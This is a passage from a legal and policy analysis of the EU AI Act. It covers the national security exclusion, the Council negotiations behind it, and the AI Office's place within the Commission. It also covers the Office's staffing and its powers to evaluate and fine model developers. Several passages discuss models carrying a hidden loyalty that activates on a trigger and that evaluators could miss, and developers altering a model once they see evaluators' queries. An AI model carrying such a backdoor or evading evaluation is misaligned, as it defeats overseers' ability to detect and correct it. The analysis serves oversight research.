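Other sources support parts of the account. An anonymous participant from the Parliament told Investigate Europe that the fight over the exemption was among the toughest and that Parliament lost it. In December 2023, Agence Europe reported that the Council seemed to have the upper hand on security. But Henning relays a report that Parliament's two lead negotiators were divided, with the liberal Dragoș Tudorache supporting the Council's demands at least for a time and the social democrat Brando Benifei opposing them.

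The investigation is least reliable on what the exclusion allows. The journalists write that police could freely use AI surveillance on political protests if they had national security concerns. But the Commission's interpretation is that police cannot avoid the Act by relabelling their work as national security, and the Court's definition of national security would not cover an ordinary demonstration. A government might still claim the exclusion for such surveillance, and nobody may notice in time, but that would be a misuse of the exclusion.

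### The same dispute over spyware and journalists

While negotiating the AI Act, the governments also argued about national security in another law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act, which would ban the use of spyware against journalists except in investigations of certain serious crimes or, case by case, for national security. Disclose's *France and six European states unite to authorise the spying on journalists* (2023) reports that in an internal document of 21 October 2022, France refused to have national security handled as a derogation (an exception within the law) and demanded "an explicit exclusion clause".

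This document is the most direct evidence that a government understood the legal difference and chose the exclusion on purpose. France wrote it four weeks before its representative defended the same kind of clause in the AI Act. Disclose links the French position to the 2020 judgments and suggests that France and its allies wanted to avoid more such rulings. The document is consistent with that explanation, but also with France having always held this view.

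In June 2023, 25 of the 27 governments backed a version that preserved the states' responsibility for safeguarding national security. Parliament responded in October with much stricter conditions, including authorisation by an independent judge. By November, according to German officials' summary of a meeting, Italy called the national security paragraph "a red line". France, Finland and Cyprus said they were not very flexible, and Sweden, Malta and Greece took a similar view with some nuances. These seven countries had 34 per cent of the EU's population. A law needs support from governments representing 65 per cent, so the seven could block it with help from Hungary, which rejected the whole text. Most other governments went along with them, and only Portugal criticised the exception.

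That arithmetic helps explain how a determined minority of governments can get an exclusion into more than one law. Governments that care little about the exclusion have a reason to accept it if they want the rest of the law to pass. Public votes are then nearly unanimous, so only internal documents reveal which governments insisted on the exclusion.

The French ministries defended their position to Disclose with arguments that also apply to the AI Act. The defence ministry said the clause would preserve a balanced national system, in which an independent authority oversees intelligence work and journalists have extra protection. The culture ministry added that states would still have to respect fundamental rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Both arguments concern whether the state obeys the law, not whether anyone outside that state can check.

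### Does the exclusion contradict the case law?

According to Vogiatzoglou, the AI Act's national security exclusion arguably goes further than the Court of Justice's case law allows. The Court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental action, while Article 2(3) of the Act also covers private companies. She treats the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which consists mainly of the treaties and ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. If the two conflict, the case law prevails.

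One reply is that legislators may decide how much to regulate. In 2020 the Court held that governments could not invoke the treaty to exempt communications companies from a directive that already applied to them. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service. Before 2024 the EU had no general law on AI, and nobody thinks the treaties obliged it to pass one. If legislators were free not to regulate AI, they could presumably exclude some uses of it from the law.

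The exclusion was a political choice, though its defenders can also argue that the treaty required it by reserving national security to the states. That argument is much less convincing, because governments made nearly the same one in 2020 and lost. On the Court's reading, Article 4(2) does not automatically exempt companies that act on a government's orders, so it hardly required the EU to exempt companies that sell AI to intelligence services. Constantino and van der Linden reach the same view of the treaty.

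The Court is therefore unlikely to strike down Article 2(3) merely because it is broader than the treaty requires. Vogiatzoglou's argument is stronger as a guide to interpretation. If judges read Article 2(3) as strictly as other security exceptions, they could hold a government to the 2020 definition of national security and give full weight to the word "exclusively". They could also read the clause on the states' competences no more broadly than the treaty provision it repeats.

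A challenger might also argue under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that legislators may not leave people unprotected whenever a private supplier helps an intelligence service. That argument would be difficult to win because data protection law still covers part of the same activity, and because the Court would have to impose duties on companies that legislators had deliberately exempted.

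The exclusion is therefore probably valid but narrower than some governments would like. This narrower scope would bring some mixed-use systems back under the Act, but it would not let the AI Office examine the work of an intelligence service that uses a system only for national security.

### How a case could reach the Court

National courts referred the 2020 cases to the Court of Justice, and a case on Article 2(3) could take the same route. A national court can ask the Court what an EU law means or whether it is valid, and the answer binds other national courts facing a similar issue. A supplier might start such a case by appealing against a fine and claiming that the exclusion protects it. Someone whom police identified using an intelligence service's software might argue that the exclusion did not apply.

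Such a person would first have to learn that the software existed. In France and Belgium, campaigners could challenge the data retention laws because parliaments and governments had published them. The British practice was secret until the government admitted it. A published national law that authorises AI surveillance for national security is therefore more likely to be challenged than an undisclosed system, however intrusive that system is.

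The Commission could also bring a case itself under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets it start infringement proceedings against a member state that breaks EU law and take the state to the Court if it does not comply. In the October 2023 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU envisaged this for systematic abuse of the rules on live face recognition that the state concerned had done nothing to correct. However, the Commission chooses which cases to bring, and it would need evidence about a system that the government says is outside the Commission's authority.

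A dispute over information could also bring the exclusion before the EU's courts. If the AI Office's questions led to a formal Commission decision against a model developer, the developer could challenge that decision by arguing that the model served only national security. The judges would then have to decide whether the exclusion covers models at all.

No case had reached the Court of Justice when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, and a ruling could take years. In Privacy International, about three years passed between the British tribunal's judgment and the Court's.

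### Which law still applies to excluded uses

A system outside the AI Act may still fall under data protection law, where the 2020 judgments have their clearest effect. Vogiatzoglou relies on them to argue that data protection law still applies when an agency's AI system uses data from companies or the police. The judgments fully support this argument for the company's handling of the data, because an order to an internet provider to retain, search or hand over records has to meet the Court's conditions.

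The 2020 judgments support Vogiatzoglou's broader view less clearly once the records have lawfully reached an intelligence service. The service's analysts may then run an AI system on them without further help from the company. That looks like the purely governmental activity that the Court left to national law, and on European Law Blog's interpretation, the treaty exemption covers exactly such agencies. The broader view is possible, but the judgments do not settle it. EU law might therefore govern how data reach an AI system but not what the system does with them.

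| What the intelligence service does | EU data protection law | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a phone company to run an analysis on its customers' data | Applies | Applies |
| Orders the company to hand over records | Applies to the order | Applies |
| Runs its own AI system on records it has received | Disputed | Applies |
| Runs its own AI system on signals it intercepted itself | Probably does not apply | Applies |

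The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. All EU member states are parties to the Convention, and it has no general exclusion for national security, so it covers every row of the table. Intelligence services must respect the right to private life, and people can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying their national courts. But the court decides complaints after the event and cannot send inspectors to look for systems that nobody has complained about.

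Governments also secured a national-security clause in the Council of Europe's newer AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and Article 3 allows states to exempt national security activities. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), ECNL warned that negotiators in the EU and the Council of Europe were considering such exclusions at the same time. It feared that governments could bring back banned AI systems by labelling them as national security tools, and it called for risk and impact assessments before and during their use.

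Vogiatzoglou finds that clause especially hard to justify, since the same organisation's older human rights convention has no such clause. The clause does refer to states' existing duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The official explanatory report lists the relevant treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state that uses the exemption is still bound by these treaties but avoids the duties that the new treaty would have added for AI.

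National law also applies. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that the AI Act's exemptions will change little in practice, because an exemption does not make a practice legal and national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured. She said that oversight usually begins after a violation and that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who are unable to complain or do not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.

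## The AI Office's position inside the European Commission

Even where the AI Act clearly covers a government's AI, someone has to decide whether to inquire about it. For general-purpose models, the Commission decides, because the AI Office has no legal existence of its own. The definition that accompanies the AI Act's *Article 64* describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A developer that objects to the Office's demands has to sue the Commission, and the Office cannot take a member state, the Commission or anyone else to court.

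### A department with two jobs

The European Commission set up the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the AI Act. The Commission can revise the decision without their approval. The Office became part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. It must work within that department's annual management plan, which sets priorities, and follow the Commission's internal processes.

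*EU AI Office* (2024), by the civil-society group CAIDP Europe, describes the Office as only a slight adaptation of its predecessor, the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. The founding decision fits that description, because it staffed the Office with officials who already worked on AI in DG CONNECT or whom the department moved from other tasks. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, paid for other staff and for operations.

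The Office has to enforce the AI Act and also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, to help the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the enforcement. The other four deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and the life sciences, and AI "for societal good". In late 2026, according to the Commission, the Office was inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. The OECD describes the Office as the Commission's representative on AI in forums such as the G7 and the G20.

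Regulators often promote the industry they supervise, which is practical because both jobs use the same technical knowledge. The combination causes a particular difficulty when the regulator monitors governments. The Office helps other Commission departments use AI in their policy areas, and one of its listed initiatives, GenAI4EU, supports generative AI in the public sector. A ministry's rapid adoption of AI is a success for the units that promote AI but might be a problem for the units that enforce the Act, and both report to the same management.

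### Who signs a fine

The Office investigates possible breaches and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. The power to fine a model developer or order a model off the market belongs to the Commission itself, which in practice means the 27 commissioners acting together as the College.

Officials in the two enforcement units would start a case by gathering the documents and drafting a decision. Other Commission departments would then comment on the draft. The responsible commissioner, currently Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio is technological sovereignty, would put it to the College of 27 commissioners. Under Article 250 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a majority of commissioners can adopt the decision, though they usually seek consensus. The College can delegate routine measures, such as a simple request for documents, to one commissioner or a senior official.

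An official who found a hidden loyalty in a model therefore could not order its withdrawal. Withdrawal would require the agreement of politicians responsible for trade, defence and industry, including a commissioner from the country whose government would benefit from the loyalty. That commissioner could be outvoted, but would know about the case before the vote.

### How many people do the work

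Reports from mid-2026 put the Office's staff at anywhere from 36 to 145, depending on whether they count one unit or the whole Office. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, cites Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the European Parliament, which gave a total of more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the Office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

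The 36 people are almost certainly the safety unit's staff, counted on a different date or by a different method. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two enforcement units' combined staff at 71, one fewer than the total from the official's figures. About half of the Office's staff therefore work on enforcement, and about half of those work on the risks of the most advanced models.

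The AI Office took roughly two years to reach the size the Commission had initially announced. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), it was to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024. In the European Business Review that December, Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, put the number at about 85, including 30 working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200.

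Meanwhile the Office's job grew. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to centralise more enforcement, and *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire another 53 people. By July 2026 the number was 38. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented these hires as an expansion already under way. Soares describes them as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and the official recruitment notice supports her account.

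That notice, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), invites applications for about 40 posts during 2027, probably much the same ones. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. These temporary contracts are hard to reconcile with a non-binding recital in the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council called for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. Article 64 entitles the Office to adequate resources, but without prejudice to the yearly budget negotiations.

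Christoph relays a recommendation by Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Because all 160 would supervise models, the figure should be compared with the 38 people in the safety unit or, at most, the 72 in both enforcement units, rather than with the Office's total staff of 145. If the Commission filled all 40 new posts and nobody left, the two units would have about 112 people, some of whom would still spend their time on rules for AI systems rather than models.

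Money aside, the Office struggles to hire because applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American specialists in testing advanced models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year. It also reported a budget of €46.5 million for the Office, compared with the British institute's initial £100 million. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, credited its freedom from much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy. The institute also belongs to a government department, so that freedom evidently does not require a separate agency. But the institute cannot fine anyone, so it needs fewer lawyers and less procedure.

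Even if the Office had 160 supervisors, they would have been recruited to supervise companies. The recruitment notice is for experts in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation, and it also mentions fundamental rights. None of the profiles includes experience in overseeing security services or police forces. The Office could hire people with that experience later, but in 2026 it was not planning to.

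### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The AI Office can draw on outside experts for some of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced on 1 June that the Commission had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts for two-year terms. Most are academics, and the rest come from public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society. They serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests publicly. The Panel is also open to people the Office could not employ, and it has members from Canada, the United States, China and Australia. No country may have more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the Panel.

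The Panel's most important power, under Article 90 of the AI Act, is to send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties on systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. According to Christoph, an alert can lead the Office to evaluate the model, and the Office may appoint Panel members to carry out the evaluation.

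The Panel's power to issue alerts is the nearest thing in the Act to an inquiry that starts outside the Commission. Once 60 well-known scientists have filed a formal warning, officials would find it hard to claim later that they had not known. But the Commission does not have to respond to an alert. The Panel cannot demand documents from a developer and can only ask the Commission to do so. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, so an expert whose warning led to no action could not simply take the evidence to a newspaper. The Commission also selects the experts and decides whether to renew their terms.

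An alert from the Panel under Article 90 has to concern a model. Evidence that a developer had built loyalty to a head of government into a widely sold model might well qualify. If a ministry used a sound model to rank its critics, the Panel would have nothing to report, because the fault would lie in the use. At its special meeting on 9 October 2026, the Panel discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI systems that improve themselves, as its mandate would suggest.

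National market surveillance authorities may also call on the Panel's experts, which can bring the Panel closer to state use of AI. The Omnibus simplified the fees that member states pay for this. An authority that decided to examine a police system could pay for expertise it lacked, but the decision to examine the system would rest with the authority.

A separate Advisory Forum includes academics, companies and civil society, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-rights group, and another from a Portuguese AI company. The Forum's members know more about the abuse of state power than the Panel's do, but the Forum only gives advice.

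### Independent of whom?

The Office is fairly independent of the companies it supervises. It is funded by the EU budget rather than by fees from developers, and its staff are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Its weakness is that it depends on developers for information. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office also has a mandate to promote European AI, which could make it awkward to fine a European developer that other units of the Office are trying to help.

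Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. Member governments must not try to influence commissioners in their work.

National governments choose the commissioners, with Parliament's approval. The European Council proposes a president, whom Parliament elects. The government of every other member state then suggests a candidate, the Council of the EU and the president-elect agree on the list, and Parliament votes on the whole team before the European Council appoints it. A commissioner who wants a second five-year term normally needs their government to nominate them again. The people who would vote on a case embarrassing to a government therefore include one who may owe their job to that government. Commissioners are not obliged by this process to do what a government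 wants, and many have annoyed their own governments.

Governments also have everyday contact with the Office. Their representatives sit on the AI Board, which coordinates how national authorities apply the Act and for which the Office provides the secretariat. When the Board met on 18 November 2026, with Ireland in the chair, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and of the practices the Act bans. The Board can only advise, but the Office needs its members to answer letters and to help with investigations that involve public authorities, so a dispute with one government would make its work harder. This is a practical question because Hungary in 2025 allowed police to use face recognition against people at banned Pride marches.

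The Office has no independence from the Commission's political leadership. No rule stops a commissioner from telling its staff which cases to pursue first or leave alone. By contrast, Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states' authorities to use their powers independently and without bias.

The EU does have a body with much stronger guarantees, the European Data Protection Supervisor. Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 sets out its status.

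| | AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of a Commission department | Separate, independent authority |
| Who chooses the head | The Commission | Parliament and the Council together, from a Commission shortlist |
| Who can remove the head | The Commission | Only the Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post |
| Who decides on a sanction | The College of commissioners | The Supervisor |
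| Source of money | DG CONNECT and the Digital Europe Programme | Its own heading in the EU budget |
| Whom it supervises | Developers of general-purpose models and of some AI systems | EU institutions and agencies |

These guarantees have had practical effects. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the Commission's own use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and ordered changes. A unit of DG CONNECT seems very unlikely to publish such a finding. But the governments that agreed to this strong supervisor limited its authority to EU bodies, so it cannot oversee a national police force or ministry.

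### Political pressure in comparable cases

The Commission has held its powers to enforce the AI Act only since August 2026, so nobody outside it can yet say how it behaves when a case becomes politically difficult. It has enforced other laws against large technology companies for longer, and two of those cases show what can happen between the officials who prepare a decision and the commissioners who make it.

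The Commission opened an inquiry into Google's advertising technology in June 2021 and planned to announce a fine on 1 September 2025. MLex's *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* reported that the Commission put the decision on hold hours before the announcement because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reported that senior figures outside the competition team were worried about the decision's timing and severity. Insurance Journal's *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (2025) cited three people who said the Commission was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5 to 15 per cent, as promised in a trade deal.

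The Commission never confirmed this. Its competition spokesperson declined to comment on the delay, according to Macfarlanes' *Google adtech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*. Šefčovič said he supported the investigation and his colleague Teresa Ribera, who led it, according to Crofts (2025) in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*. He said the case was complex and needed thorough assessment, and that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary".

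The reports of a trade motive rest on anonymous sources, and some outlets may have used the same ones. But the reports agree, and the objection came from the trade commissioner. On 5 September, four days late, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and ordered it to end the practices. There is no public evidence that the objection changed the amount. The delay did little harm after a four-year inquiry, and the decision stood despite a threat of American retaliation.

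Šefčovič's own defence matters more for the AI Office. If it is normal for a commissioner with another portfolio to stop a finished decision, the same can happen to a decision under the AI Act, which goes through the same College. Ribera also had a stronger position than the AI Office would have. Competition is a separate portfolio with a large department and decades of rulings behind it, whereas the commissioner in charge of AI enforcement must also promote the growth of Europe's technology industry.

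The Commission took just under two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). This was the first non-compliance decision under that law (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had misled users with its paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and failed to give researchers proper access to data.

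*EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), by the campaign group EDRi, welcomed the decision as proof that the Commission would enforce the law despite political pressure. That reading is fair but incomplete. The proceedings had begun with a wider set of suspicions, which Christoph lists as content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. The December decision left out content moderation, the subject on which American politicians most often accuse the EU of censorship. The Commission may have been cautious, or it may have finished first with the breaches that were easiest to prove, and the decision alone does not show which.

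In July 2026 the Commission announced another fine for Google, of €890 million, under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", as Soares reports. A few weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Trump's warning evidently did not keep the Office from sending them. However, requesting documents is a smaller step than imposing a fine, and the College has yet to face a proposed fine under the AI Act.

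*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September 2026 New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews. According to the report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. The report also found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's German party, said around that time that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

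The Google and X cases are well documented because both ended in a fine. If commissioners quietly discourage a case before anyone drafts a decision, there may be no leak and nothing to report, so the evidence may omit such cases. The pressure in the Google and X cases came from a foreign government on behalf of its companies. A case that embarrassed a member state would bring pressure from a government that votes on the Commission's budget and laws and has its own nominee among the commissioners. Such pressure would probably work at least as well, but neither case involved it.

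### Would a separate agency do better?

There are good arguments for keeping the Office inside the Commission. The Commission can fine a developer directly, and Christoph contrasts this with data protection law, which 27 sets of national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. A developer worth hundreds of billions is also more likely to take the Commission seriously than it would a new agency with a hundred staff.

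The Commission also answers to Parliament. Virkkunen's staffing figures became public because a Polish member asked for them. Parliament can dismiss the Commission by two thirds of the votes cast, but only as a whole, which is too drastic for a dispute over one AI investigation. A question about a confidential case will usually get a vague answer.

In 1958, the Court of Justice held in *Meroni*, a case about scrap-metal subsidies, that a European institution may give another body clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court applied this rule less strictly in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency, ESMA, keep a power to ban short selling in emergencies because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each decision. ESMA also fines credit rating agencies.

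The case law therefore allows an AI agency but restricts what it could do. Testing a model or checking whether a developer has submitted complete documents involves limited discretion. Deciding whether a systemic risk is serious enough to take a model off the European market involves much more, and lawmakers might have to leave that decision with the Commission.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality and would mainly coordinate national authorities. The final Act did not adopt this proposal. It would have made the Office independent of the College of Commissioners, but most members of its management board would have represented national supervisory authorities. This structure might have worked well for supervising companies, but it could have been worse than the present arrangement for monitoring governments,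 because the board's members would have come from the same states whose ministries were being monitored.

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) offers a less drastic model. It is administratively part of the Commission, but EU law forbids its director-general to take instructions on investigations from anyone, including the Commission. A director-general who thinks the Commission is interfering can bring a case against it before the Court of Justice. Lawmakers could give the head of the AI Office the same protection and leave decisions on fines to the College of Commissioners.

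Such a split would suit a monitor, which needs to investigate and publish findings but can leave punishment to others. It would also avoid most of the difficulty with *Meroni*. If the law let the Office publish without the College's consent, the College could still refuse to act on a finding, but only after the finding was known. Neither this reform nor a separate agency would widen the Act's scope, so the monitor still could not examine an intelligence service's own systems.

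Article 112 of the AI Act provides an occasion to discuss such changes. The Commission must evaluate how the Office works by 2 August 2028, including whether it needs more powers and resources.

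## The Office's powers over model developers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to answer questions, open the model to inspection, reduce its risks or take it off the market. It can fine a developer that refuses. It can use these powers only to enforce the developer's own duties or to deal with dangerous models.

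Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of model providers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models, must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, providers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the Office's first year of enforcement mainly concerns newer models.

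### From a request to a recall

The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's summary of the Office's frequently asked questions. It may use its formal powers if these talks do not resolve its concerns.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Because requests must serve that purpose, officials can ask how a developer reduces the risks of its model, but they could not simply ask what a ministry does with the model.

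The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* puts the threshold at one third of the members, or 20 of 60 experts. A formal alert needs a simple majority.

The second step is an evaluation of the model itself. Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows this if the information from the provider is not enough to judge its compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Panel.

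The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but governments would learn of it in advance through their representatives on the Board. Advance notice is harmless if the Office wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks. But if the Office suspected that someone had built a hidden loyalty to one of those governments into the model, the consultation could warn the people under suspicion.

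The third step is Article 93, which Christoph explains lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before that, the Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed.

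EU competition law has a similar procedure, in which a company changes its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that it broke the law. Such a settlement can remove a danger much faster than litigation. But it produces no official finding about what the company did, and a monitor would want to publish one.

### What inspectors can ask to see

The AI Act describes an evaluation only in outline. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details. It appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu as the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

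When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. The decision can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection. Access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

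This is far more access than a customer or outside researcher normally gets, and it matters for the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A model with a hidden loyalty could behave normally until it receives a particular name or instruction, so evaluators who can only send it questions would have to guess the trigger. Evaluators with the weights and source code can also look for unusual behaviour inside the model, though they may still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

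The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would trace or record its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the developer could read the evaluators' questions, learn what they suspected, and might change the model before they finished. This protection helps most when someone inside the company is responsible for the problem.

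All these duties fall on the provider. If a ministry runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the provider cannot give the Office access to that copy.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, pick experts from a standing list or use public procurement. To judge whether experts are independent of providers, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. A provider can object to an expert, giving its reasons.

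The listed criteria do not mention ties to a government. Each expert must declare their interests, which may reveal such ties, but the criteria were plainly written for conflicts of interest between inspectors and developers. An expert who also worked for a defence ministry could meet them. Like Panel members, the experts must keep what they learn confidential.

### How a case proceeds

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model without opening formal proceedings, which it needs to do only if it is considering a fine. Before opening proceedings, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market while it investigates. To do so, it must provisionally find that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

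If officials conclude that the provider broke the rules, they send it preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply. It can then ask to see the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions but may not share them with the provider. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period.

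If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings with a decision. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. For example, the Commission could reopen proceedings if its decision to close them had relied on a developer's lie that its model contained no hidden loyalty.

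The regulation also affects how much the public would learn. The Commission may not publish business secrets or other confidential information obtained for the proceedings, but it can publish material a company has marked as confidential if it concludes that the label is wrong or that the interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in confidentiality. It must first notify the company and give it a week to object, and it can then overrule any objections in a reasoned decision. The Commission is therefore allowed, but not required, to publish uncomfortable facts about a developer, at least once it has opened formal proceedings.

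### What a refusal can cost

Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine. Christoph, in Lawfare, gives a general ceiling of 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for providers that ignore a request for information or deny access for an evaluation.

The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets one ceiling on fines, 3 per cent or €15 million, for every intentional or negligent infringement, and does not contain the lower figure. The ceiling is the same whether a provider breaches its main duties, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a required measure or refuses access to its model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes the Omnibus changes, confirms the 3 per cent.

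The lower ceiling probably comes from a different article. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's overview of the penalties, lists 1 per cent or €7.5 million as the maximum under Article 99(5) for giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, mentions fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, but according to the Steptoe overview that is the ceiling for using AI in ways that the Act bans.

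The Commission could fine a developer that refuses to hand over a test report up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of their turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine under Article 101 | Maximum for withheld information if the lower ceiling applied |
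|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €200 million |

The difference affects a developer's incentives. If the missing report would prove that the developer had neglected a safety duty, a lower ceiling for withholding information could let the developer limit its risk to €200 million by hiding the report, as long as nobody found the breach in another way. Hiding the report carries the same maximum fine as the breach when there is a single ceiling. The Commission has not yet shown how close to these maximums its fines would be.

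Article 101 also makes a provider liable for failing to comply with a single request. In practice, the Commission seems likely to give a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

### The first requests

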